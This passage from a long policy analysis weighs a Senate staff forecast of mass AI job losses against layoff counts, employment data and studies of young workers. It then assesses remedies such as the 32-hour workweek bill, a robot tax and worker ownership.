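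JPMorgan was the only one of the four to estimate how many jobs it expected AI to save, but this was a forecast. The staff gave no evidence connecting the 1,000 layoffs of early 2025 with AI. They also quoted the bank's annual filing, which mentions that AI-related displacement could hurt morale. Companies use such filings to list possible risks, so the statement is weak evidence that this has happened.

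UnitedHealth is the weakest case. Its AI was supposed to route calls, and the 30,000 figure comes from an article about a reported buyout target, so it isn't a count of people who left.

AI can also lead to layoffs without doing any of the workers' tasks. Meta, another company in the staff's table, told investors that its strong business "enables us to invest heavily in our AI efforts". A company that spends billions on data centers may cut its payroll to help pay for them. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts layoffs, said in April 2026 that even where AI isn't replacing individual jobs, the money for those roles is going to it. Layoffs made to fund AI don't support GPT-4.1's ratings of what machines can do.

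### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted 214,218 from 2023 through November 2026, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

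The monthly figures vary too much to measure what AI can do. The planned job cuts that employers blamed on AI fell from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November, but AI's ability to replace workers didn't change that much over those months.

Procter & Gamble may account for much of November's jump. The company said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts in November for all consumer products companies and 15,790 for all employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. If most of those cuts are Procter & Gamble's, most of the jobs counted in November will disappear over the next four years.

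The count also depends on what companies say. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic has a reason to blame AI, because investors may prefer hearing about new technology to hearing about bad planning. Critics call this "AI washing". A company that fears angry customers or politicians has a reason not to mention AI. A company that stops replacing people who quit doesn't have to announce anything, so neither Goldman nor Challenger would count those jobs.

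The yearly totals could reflect either more automation or more AI washing. From January through November, employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, up 160% from the same months of 2025. Total announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510, so AI's share rose to 21%. Much of the overall drop came from government, where announced cuts fell by 92%. Checking a company's explanation would require knowing which work AI had taken over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast want employers to name that work in their plans.

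Goldman estimates AI's effect from employment data instead of announcements. As of June 2026, it put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Its economists see the effect in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by October they also saw it in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

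AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centers are 319,000 above their normal trend. This estimate of extra employment can't be subtracted from the 208,000 layoffs, which are a count of announcements. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers have the skills to do them.

### Employment in exposed occupations

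The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a yearly count of jobs by occupation, which doesn't depend on anyone's explanation for a layoff. The bureau had flagged 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as exposed to AI. Employment in them fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). Customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople lost the most jobs. Employment of medical secretaries grew fast, so employment in the rest of the group fell by more than 0.2%.

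A fall of 0.2% is about 20,000 jobs. If the 18 occupations had grown as fast as the rest of the economy, they would have gained about 80,000 jobs, a difference of about 100,000. The staff predicted losses of 83% for customer service representatives and 80% for secretaries. The bureau's figures support the staff on which office jobs would shrink, but not on how much. Some of these jobs were also shrinking long before chatbots, as companies moved customer service overseas and managers began typing their own letters.

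The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), published five days before the staff report, covered the whole economy for the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were eliminating a lot of jobs, workers should be shifting quickly from exposed occupations into others. The mix of occupations had changed slightly faster than in earlier periods, but the change had begun before AI was in wide use and had no visible connection with exposure. According to Fortune's article, an update in early 2026 had much the same result and also found that people from highly exposed jobs were not spending longer out of work.

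Goldman's economists have since seen signs of change on that last point. Displaced workers were taking about five weeks longer to find a job, with those aged 35 and over affected most, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Young workers

A test of the whole economy can easily miss a large change in a small group, and several researchers think they have found one among people in their early twenties. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 million to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. The Stanford economists ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using the ratings from "GPTs are GPTs", and split them into five groups.

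Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure of 19% is how far the exposed jobs have fallen behind:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. Total employment in this age group fell by only 2%, so the gap doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of young people's jobs. Experienced workers in exposed occupations did about as well as those in other occupations.

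The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. The person who loses out is often a graduate who was never hired and so doesn't appear in layoff counts. The Senate staff wrote instead about "displaced" employees.

The strongest evidence that AI is responsible comes from records of how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, but didn't follow the same pattern where people mostly use Claude for help. High interest rates wouldn't obviously cause that difference.

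Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested several other explanations. This table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group of occupations lagged behind employment of the same age group in the least exposed group, after adjusting for each explanation.

| Adjustment | Lag in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
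| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| All three together | 8 |

Education explains about half of the lag, and interest rates explain almost none of it. After all three adjustments, the remaining lag is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so it could be due to chance.

How to interpret this depends on why education matters. If employers have become less interested in hiring new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment correctly removes a false signal. But AI may be good at what colleges teach, and the adjustment would then remove part of AI's real effect. The economists found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which supports the second interpretation. However, exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues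 don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Even if it did, the number of jobs is small so far. The two most exposed groups had 57% of the jobs held by people aged 22 to 25 in 2022 and are now 21 points behind, so the shortfall is about 12% of that age group's employment. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the missing jobs come to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, over more than three and a half years.

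ADP's records are also of little use for checking the largest job losses the staff predicted, because the sample has too few retail and restaurant workers and the exposure ratings cover only language models.

### Where other studies disagree

Two papers from September 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by college major. Among those whose majors were most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The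 result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

Both could be right. A computer science graduate who ends up working in a café is employed but earns much less. If the damage is limited to a few majors, it will look smaller in an average over all graduates.

The household survey may also be too small to settle the question. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses it to track how often 22- to 25-year-olds without a job move into the most exposed occupations, compared with workers aged 30 to 49. The rate hardly changed, which counts against the idea that employers have stopped hiring young people for these jobs. But about 2.7% of the young group made such a move in a typical month, and the margin of error on the change is roughly 0.8 percentage points, so the survey could miss a drop of a quarter.

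Evidence from individual firms is mixed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting AI cut junior employment relative to senior employment, mostly by hiring more slowly. Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI adoption was not the main reason for falling early-career employment in Denmark. Danish employers may behave differently from American ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI causes every decline in graduate employment.

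AI may be affecting pay rather than jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, mostly among low earners. This would fit the staff's argument that employers keep the gains from technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, found that employment changed while base pay held steady. Low-paid workers' wages also moved unusually in the years after the pandemic, which makes AI's effect hard to isolate.

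Experienced workers may also face some risk. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) use unemployment insurance claims to look for job losses linked to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite related work by Hyman that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated Californians in jobs exposed to AI.

### The national job market

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and unemployment fell to 4.0%, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). A change of 6,000 is too small to distinguish from zero in a survey of this kind. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) reports that monthly changes in 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March. Employment still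 grew over the previous year, though weakly, by an average of 67,000 jobs a month, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls* (2026).

AI is only one possible reason for the weakness. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) attributes it to high interest rates and inflation, which make employers reluctant to expand. The labor force also shrank by a million over the year as the population aged and immigration fell, leaving fewer people to hire. This helps explain how unemployment could drop in a month when employers cut jobs. The economist Carl Weinberg, whom Rainey quotes, thinks employers can't add many jobs because nearly everyone who wants work already has it.

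A shortage of workers can't be the whole explanation, though. Employers who are short of workers usually raise pay, but hourly wages grew only 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so demand for workers must be weak too. AI could be part of the reason, but the national figures don't separate its effect from the effect of interest rates.

The records rule out a wave of layoffs. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record, according to Lichtenberg.

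### The pace the prediction implies

If the 97 million job losses the staff predicted were spread evenly over ten years, employers would eliminate 9.7 million jobs a year, or about 808,000 a month. If all of those cuts were layoffs, monthly layoffs would rise by half, from 1.6 million to 2.4 million. In November, 6.9 million people were unemployed nationwide, fewer than the 9.7 million who would lose their jobs each year.

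This table converts the main estimates to a yearly rate.

| Measure | Jobs per year | Share of 9.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts blamed on AI, January–November 2026 (Challenger) | 155,000 | 1.6% |
| Goldman's estimate of AI's net effect, June 2026 | 132,000 | 1.4% |
| Shortfall in 18 exposed occupations, 2024–25 (BLS) | 100,000 | 1.0% |
| Young workers' shortfall, if AI caused all of it | At most 540,000 | At most 5.5% |

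The last row applies the 1.2% from the ADP sample to the country's roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so it is only a rough ceiling. The measures also overlap, and some count net changes in jobs while the staff's figure counts gross losses. But none comes close to the pace of losses if the staff's total were spread evenly over time.

The staff never said the losses would come evenly, however. If losses began at 155,000 in the first year and grew by the same percentage every year, they would have to grow by about 88% a year to total 97 million after ten years. Only 4 million jobs would have disappeared by the end of the fifth year, so records from the first year can't rule out this path. Cuts blamed on AI grew by more than 88% in 2026. But on this path, employers would eliminate about 45 million jobs in the tenth year alone, more than a quarter of all US jobs. Few employers could reorganize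 that quickly, even if enough robots existed.

A smaller acceleration is much more plausible. In the Census Bureau's survey, only 25% of US workplaces used AI in late 2026, and about 28% more expected to within six months, according to Lichtenberg. The payroll data also end in June 2026, before the models came out that more than doubled the best score on freelance projects, so any effect those models have on employment would appear only in later data.

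Goldman expects the current mix of little hiring and few layoffs to last about another year before AI begins to displace more people, though a recession could bring that on sooner. Others doubt that this displacement will happen at all. Lichtenberg quotes the writer Richard Hanania, who argues that managers often keep people for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame when things go wrong. A recession would test that argument, because employers would have less money to keep those workers.

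A recession would also make AI's effect harder to measure at first, because employers lay people off in every recession. The effect would be easier to see in the recovery, when most employers normally hire again. If customer service and clerical jobs didn't recover when sales did, as routine jobs didn't after earlier recessions, that would be much better evidence of automation than any company's announcement.

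## The four-day workweek and the other remedies

Few of the predicted job losses have appeared so far, but most of the remedies in the staff report don't depend on the 97 million figure. The best known is a standard workweek of 32 hours "with no loss in pay". The press usually calls it a four-day week, though the 32 hours could also be worked over five shorter days. The Senate HELP Committee staff argued that American workers are over 400% more productive than they were in 1940, when the 40-hour week became law, and should get some of the gain as free time.

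### How the 32-hour bill would work

Sanders and Representative Mark Takano of California reintroduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act on 8 September 2026. Takano first introduced it in 2021, according to *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026), a release from his office. The bill would amend the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 to lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32. Current law lets employers schedule as many hours as they like but requires them to pay most hourly workers time and a half for hours beyond the threshold.

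The Senate's earlier version, the *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* (2024), would lower the overtime threshold to 38 hours at least 180 days after the bill became law, then to 36, 34 and 32 at yearly intervals. The 2026 bill has the same steps, according to *Federal bill would lower overtime threshold to 32 hours* (2026). It would also require time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after 12, so an employer couldn't fit the 32 hours into three long days without paying extra.

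The bill also bars employers from cutting a worker's "total workweek compensation rate" or benefits because of the change. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Reintroduces Bill to Make 32-Hour Workweek New Federal Standard*, takes this to mean that a worker whose week drops from 40 hours to 32 must keep the same weekly pay. The sponsors clearly intend that, but the 2024 text is loosely drafted. Its pay protection covers workers whom the act itself brings under the overtime rules, and most hourly workers have been under those rules for decades. An employer who cut their pay could argue in court that the protection doesn't cover them.

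The wording also matters for employers who keep the old schedule. Suppose a worker now earns $20 an hour.

| Schedule | Weekly pay | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, current law | $800 | $20.00 |
| 32 hours, same weekly pay | $800 | $25.00 |
| 40 hours, overtime based on $20 | $880 | $22.00 |
| 40 hours, overtime based on $25 | $1,100 | $27.50 |

The bill bars employers from lowering the hourly rate, but it doesn't clearly require them to raise it for someone whose hours stay the same. If employers could base overtime on the $20 rate, an hour of work would cost them less under a 40-hour week than under the shorter one. Many would keep the 40-hour week, and their workers would get a 10% raise instead of a day off. Takano's office seems comfortable with that, since it promises workers either more time off or more overtime pay.

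The House bill went to committee on the day Takano introduced it, and FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HR 10323* (2026), lists no action since. In *32-hour workweek bill revives an old benefits eligibility question*, Rosanes (2026) calls passage unlikely because Republicans control both chambers and earlier versions never got out of committee. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, said in 2024 that the proposal would "destroy some employers". The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

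### What it would cost

Paying 40 hours' wages for 32 hours' work raises the cost of each hour by 25%:

$$\frac{40}{32} = 1.25$$

Workers would then have to produce 25% more per hour to keep the labor cost of a burger or a tax return level. By the staff's figures, productivity has risen 150% since 1973, or about 1.8% a year. At that pace a 25% gain takes nearly 13 years, while the bill allows about four. Workers would also have to take the whole gain as time off, with no real rise in weekly pay.

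AI could bring a shorter week sooner. With the 15% productivity gain that Goldman Sachs expects from it, workers could produce in about 35 hours what they now produce in 40. The sociologist Juliet Schor, a leading supporter of shorter hours, estimated that gains from AI could let 35 million workers, or 28% of the workforce, move to 32 hours within a decade, according to Sataua (2026), in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring...*. Broderick (2026), in *What’s the ideal workweek?*, reports a more modest target of about 37 hours, which economists at Duke University consider optimal.

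Employers could instead pay out of profits, which the staff say absorbed most of the gains of the past 50 years. US wages and salaries come to roughly $12 trillion a year, and a quarter of that, $3 trillion, would take most of the $3.47 trillion that corporations made after tax in 2025. The bill would affect only part of those wages, but employers would have to cover a cost anywhere near $3 trillion partly through higher prices or higher productivity.

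### Sharing the gains or sharing the work

Sanders presents the shorter week mainly as a way to share the gains from technology. People would produce as much as before in less time, for the same pay. Other supporters want to share out scarce work and expect a shorter week to make businesses hire more people, according to Portside's *Congressman Wants To Make 32-Hour Workweek U.S. Law*.

These aims conflict, because the more workers' hourly output rises, the fewer new jobs the policy would create. If 100 people can produce as much in 32 hours as they did in 40, their employer doesn't need anyone else. If they produce no more per hour than before, the employer needs 125 people for the same work, and the wage bill rises by 25%.

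A serious drawback of the bill is that it could encourage the automation it is meant to protect people from. An employer who can't afford the extra 25 people might buy machines instead, because the bill would raise the hourly cost of labor by a quarter without changing the price of machines. A kiosk that isn't worth buying to replace a $20-an-hour cashier might be worth it at $25 an hour.

Work-sharing on this scale would also be far too small if the staff's forecast came true. Cutting everyone's hours by a fifth can make up for the loss of at most a fifth of the work, and the staff predicted that machines would replace about 58% of jobs. Spreading the other 42% over the same number of people would mean a week of about 17 hours. (That assumes a fixed amount of work, which is the fallacy ITIF accused the staff of.)

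### Company trials

Most trials of the four-day week follow the 100-80-100 model, in which workers get 100% of their pay for 80% of their hours and aim for 100% of their previous output. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* distinguishes this from part-time work, which cuts pay, and from compressed hours, which fit a full week's hours into fewer days.

In 2022, 61 British employers tried a shorter week for six months. By the end, 71% of employees had less burnout and 39% were less stressed, according to the University of Cambridge. Sick days fell by 65% and the number of people leaving fell by 57%, compared with the same period a year earlier. A year later, at least 54 of the 61 employers were still using the policy and at least 31 had made it permanent, according to Autonomy's *Making It Stick* (2024). Autonomy is a think tank that favors shorter hours,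 but the employers decided for themselves whether to keep the policy.

The evidence on output is much thinner. Only 23 organizations supplied usable revenue figures. Their revenue rose by an average of 1.4% during the trial, but British prices were rising by around 10% a year at the time, so real revenue may have fallen unless the researchers adjusted for inflation. *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, a fact sheet from Sanders' office, reports a much larger average increase of 35%. That increase is measured against the same months of earlier years, when many businesses were still recovering from the pandemic, so it is weak evidence for the effect of a shorter week.

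The British pilot had no comparison group. *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,896 employees who moved to a four-day week, at 141 organizations in six countries, with 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. Burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first group and barely changed in the second. Job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved too. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that stress fell even though people had less time to do their work.

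The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Fan told Gizmodo that the 12 companies had been interested in joining but didn't, and companies that didn't join may differ from those that did. Employees also knew what the trial was for and rated their own well-being. The researchers think they probably overestimated the effect, according to Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* (2026).

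Two other details matter more for the bill. The companies reorganized their work before the trial, so some of the benefit may have come from dropping pointless meetings. And average weekly hours fell only from 39 to just over 34, according to The Fiji Times' *‘How we think about the future’*, so even volunteers with months to prepare didn't get down to 32. A company that pays the same wages for 34 hours as for 39 needs about 15% more output per hour, compared with 25% for a cut from 40 hours to 32.

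Other studies have also found that workers benefit. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of cuts in hours at full pay, found better work-life balance in all 11 evaluations that measured it and better mental health in nine of 11. General health improved in only seven of 12, and one study reported slightly worse health among blue-collar workers. A shorter week may not work at companies that would never volunteer for one. A software firm may be able to cut a day without losing output, but a restaurant that already schedules people by the hour probably can't.

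### What happened when whole countries cut hours

National cuts in hours are a better test of a law because they also apply to unwilling employers. At a 2024 hearing, Sanders pointed to France's 35-hour week and the 37-hour weeks of Denmark and Norway, according to SHRM, the association of human resources managers. Economists have studied how such cuts affect jobs in several countries.

| Where and when | Standard week | Rise in hourly cost at the same weekly pay | Effect on jobs |
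|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1982 | 40 to 39 | 2.6% | Losses among affected workers |
| West German metalworking, from 1985 | 40 to 38.5 at first | 3.9% | No gain, possibly a loss |
| Portugal, 1996 | 44 to 40 | 10% | Fewer jobs lost |
| France, 2000 | 39 to 35 | 11% | No clear overall effect |
| US bill | 40 to 32 | 25% | |

France cut its workweek by only one hour in 1982, but the change came almost overnight. In *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (2002), Crépon and Kramarz compared people who had been working 40 hours with people already working slightly less. They estimated that 2% to 4% of the affected workers lost their jobs because of the change. The estimated losses were highest among minimum-wage workers, whose pay employers couldn't hold down to make up for the lost hour.

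When France moved to a 35-hour week, it gave employers more help by cutting their payroll taxes and giving small firms two extra years to comply. *The 35-Hour Workweek in France* (Estevão and Sá, 2008) used that delay to compare large firms with small ones. It found no significant effect on total employment, though more people took second jobs and some moved to small firms where they could work longer. The result may be too favorable to shorter hours because the French government covered part of employers' costs, which the American bill would not do.

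Germany cut working hours through union contracts instead of a law, and the unions wanted the cuts specifically to create jobs. Hunt (1999), in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, found that people worked less and hourly pay rose enough to protect their earnings, but employment didn't grow and may have fallen.

Portugal is the most encouraging case. *How Working Time Reduction Affects Jobs and Wages* (Raposo and van Ours, 2010) found that after the country shortened working hours, hourly wages rose, monthly pay held roughly steady and fewer jobs disappeared. But *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions in Europe* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2023), which covered reforms in several countries, including Portugal and France, found no significant effect on employment.

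On this evidence, a shorter week gives people more free time at roughly the same pay but doesn't reliably create jobs. There is also little support for opponents' predictions of mass layoffs, at least for cuts of about 10% with time to adjust. Nobody has good evidence on a cut of 20%.

### Who would get the shorter week

Of the five occupations that Sanders and the press quoted most, the 32-hour rule would clearly help only some.

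| Occupation | Effect of the 32-hour rule |
|---|---|
| Fast-food workers | Covers them, but many already work less than 32 hours |
| Teaching assistants | Covers most, though the school day already limits their hours |
| Accountants | Leaves out most, as salaried professionals |
| Truck drivers | Leaves out most who haul freight between states |
| Registered nurses | Covers those paid by the hour |

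Restaurant and hotel workers, who have the largest predicted job losses, would gain little from a 32-hour week because they already average about 26 hours. Many would rather have more hours. Rosanes points out that large employers must offer health coverage to people who average at least 30 hours, so workers who move from 40 hours to 32 would keep their coverage.

Nurses would benefit, and National Nurses United has endorsed the bill. But hospitals must be staffed around the clock, and a ward that always needs six nurses needs 1,008 hours of nursing a week. That takes 28 nurses working three 12-hour shifts each, or between 31 and 32 nurses working 32 hours each. Greater efficiency can't reduce those hours while patients need six nurses on the ward. AI note-taking has saved nurses about 3% of their time, whereas the shorter week would require 12.5% more nurses, and the country already expects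 a shortage.

The hospital could keep the 12-hour shifts and pay the daily overtime, which would mean 42 hours' pay for 36 hours' work, or 17% more. It could more easily avoid the added overtime pay for nurses on eight-hour shifts, because the 2024 text leaves in place a rule that lets hospitals agree with staff to count overtime beyond 80 hours in two weeks.

In 2015, a care home in Gothenburg, Sweden, cut assistant nurses' days from eight hours to six at full pay. The staff were healthier and happier, but the city had to hire 17 more people to cover the shifts and decided not to extend the policy because of the cost. Shorter hours could recover some of that money if fewer nurses quit, and could even ease the shortage if the nurses' union is right that bad working conditions drive people out of the job.

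Flexible scheduling helps less in jobs that involve serving clients. Autonomy's *The UK’s four-day week pilot* reports that some British companies in the pilot staggered their days off to stay open. But *Evaluation of a Reduced Work Schedule and Housing Authority Employee Wellbeing* found that in an 18-month program for public housing employees, those who dealt with clients had trouble using the shorter schedule.

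The bill would change almost nothing for truck drivers, because federal law exempts most interstate drivers from overtime pay and the 2024 text leaves that exemption in place. The staff separately proposed ending the exemption. If Congress passed the bill and ended the exemption, a driver who works 60 hours a week would earn 74 hours' regular pay, and a carrier's cost for drivers would rise from about $1 a mile to about $1.20. Aurora plans to charge more than 85 cents a mile, so a carrier's saving from replacing the driver would more than double, from under 15 cents a mile to as much as 35 cents.

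### A tax on robots

The staff also proposed making machines more expensive. They argued that the tax code favors automation over workers, largely because companies can write off equipment immediately instead of over its working life. They wanted Congress to end those immediate write-offs and add an excise tax on AI and automation. They expected ending the write-offs to raise around $1.5 trillion over ten years. The money would go to workers hurt by automation. The staff didn't propose a rate for the excise tax or say what would count as a robot.

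ITIF denied that the tax code favors machines. It said companies have always been able to deduct wages in the year they pay them, but until the 2025 tax law they generally couldn't do the same with equipment. That isn't quite right, because the 2017 tax law let them deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately through 2022, and part of it after that.

ITIF is correct that deducting wages and equipment immediately treats them alike under the corporate income tax, but the staff were right about the direction of the bias once other taxes are counted. An employer owes $3,825 in payroll tax on a $50,000 salary and none on a $50,000 robot. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), the study the staff relied on, counted all the taxes on each. It put the effective rate at about 25% to 34% on labor and, after the 2017 law, about 5% on equipment and software.

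Correcting the tax code's bias toward automation would help less than the Senate staff's forecast might suggest. Acemoglu and his coauthors calculated that the best combination of taxes, mainly lower ones on labor and higher ones on capital, would raise employment by about 4%, or roughly 6 million jobs at today's level. Their fallback was a special tax on automation if Congress couldn't make those changes.

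Rinehart thinks nobody could write a sensible robot tax. His example is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that comes in manual and automated versions. Workers often use these controllers on production lines that are only partly automated, so taxing them could hurt the people the tax was meant to protect. AI software is even harder to define, since a spreadsheet may now include a chatbot that does half of a bookkeeper's work. Ending the write-offs would mostly avoid this problem, because the tax code already defines equipment. Rinehart also considers a robot tax redundant, since companies already pay tax on profits and often on machinery.

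ITIF mainly objects that the tax would slow productivity and wage growth and could shift much of US manufacturing to China. The damage would depend on the rate, and economists who have tried to calculate the best rate get low numbers. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Costinot and Werning put it at between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles concluded that a tax makes sense while people who trained for routine jobs are still working and can't easily switch to other work, but should end once they retire.

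A tax that small would barely slow automation. If a $100,000 robot saves $40,000 a year in wages, it pays for itself in two and a half years, and a 3.7% tax adds about a month. The 32-hour week would speed up automation by much more than the tax would slow it, because it would make each hour of work 25% more expensive and cut the payback time to two years. The staff didn't discuss how the two policies would interact.

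### The other proposals

Several of the staff's proposals would give workers a share of the income from machines. Large companies would have to give workers at least 20% of their stock within ten years and let them elect at least 45% of the board. People laid off because of AI would get severance in stock. If income shifts from wages to the owners of machines, giving workers stock would address the problem more directly than a shorter week, but it would leave out anyone who works for a small business.

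The staff cited Germany as a model for worker directors. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared German companies that had to give workers a third of the board's seats with similar ones that didn't. Wages were about the same in both groups, but the companies with worker directors invested more in buildings and machinery, so worker directors might not slow automation.

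Most of the remaining list is older than the debate over AI:

- Make it easier to form a union and punish employers who break the law to stop one.
- Raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to at least $17.
- Guarantee paid family leave, sick leave and pensions.
- Ban companies from buying back their own stock.
- Lend at least $10 billion to help workers buy the businesses they work for.
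- Improve unemployment insurance, and make companies report when automation causes a layoff.

ITIF called the forecast a setup for this agenda. That is a fair criticism of the report's argument, since Sanders supported many of these policies before the ChatGPT-based forecast existed, but it isn't a reason to reject the policies. ITIF itself supports better unemployment insurance, paid parental leave and a minimum wage of at least $12.

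### What Congress has considered since

Lawmakers have since concentrated on the less divisive remedies on that list. On 23 October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed that after a sharp rise in unemployment, people could collect unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, twice as long as now, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Many of the other recent bills would pay for training.

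Wyden's trigger doesn't require anyone to prove that AI caused a particular layoff, and it costs little if the predicted losses never come. But unemployment insurance generally requires a work history, so the trigger would do nothing for graduates who never get hired, and the payroll records so far show the clearest change in young people's hiring.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025 to improve data on AI's effects on the workforce, and Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, is promoting it with him. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department and develop ways to measure which tasks machines can take over, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). It would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor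 in a mass layoff, much as the Democratic staff had proposed.

Disclosure would still depend on employers' own explanations, which are unreliable. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, suggested two ways to get better data. The government could link companies' survey answers about AI to their later hiring and wages, and it could add each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file. Researchers could then check whether companies that adopt AI go on to employ fewer bookkeepers than similar companies that don't.
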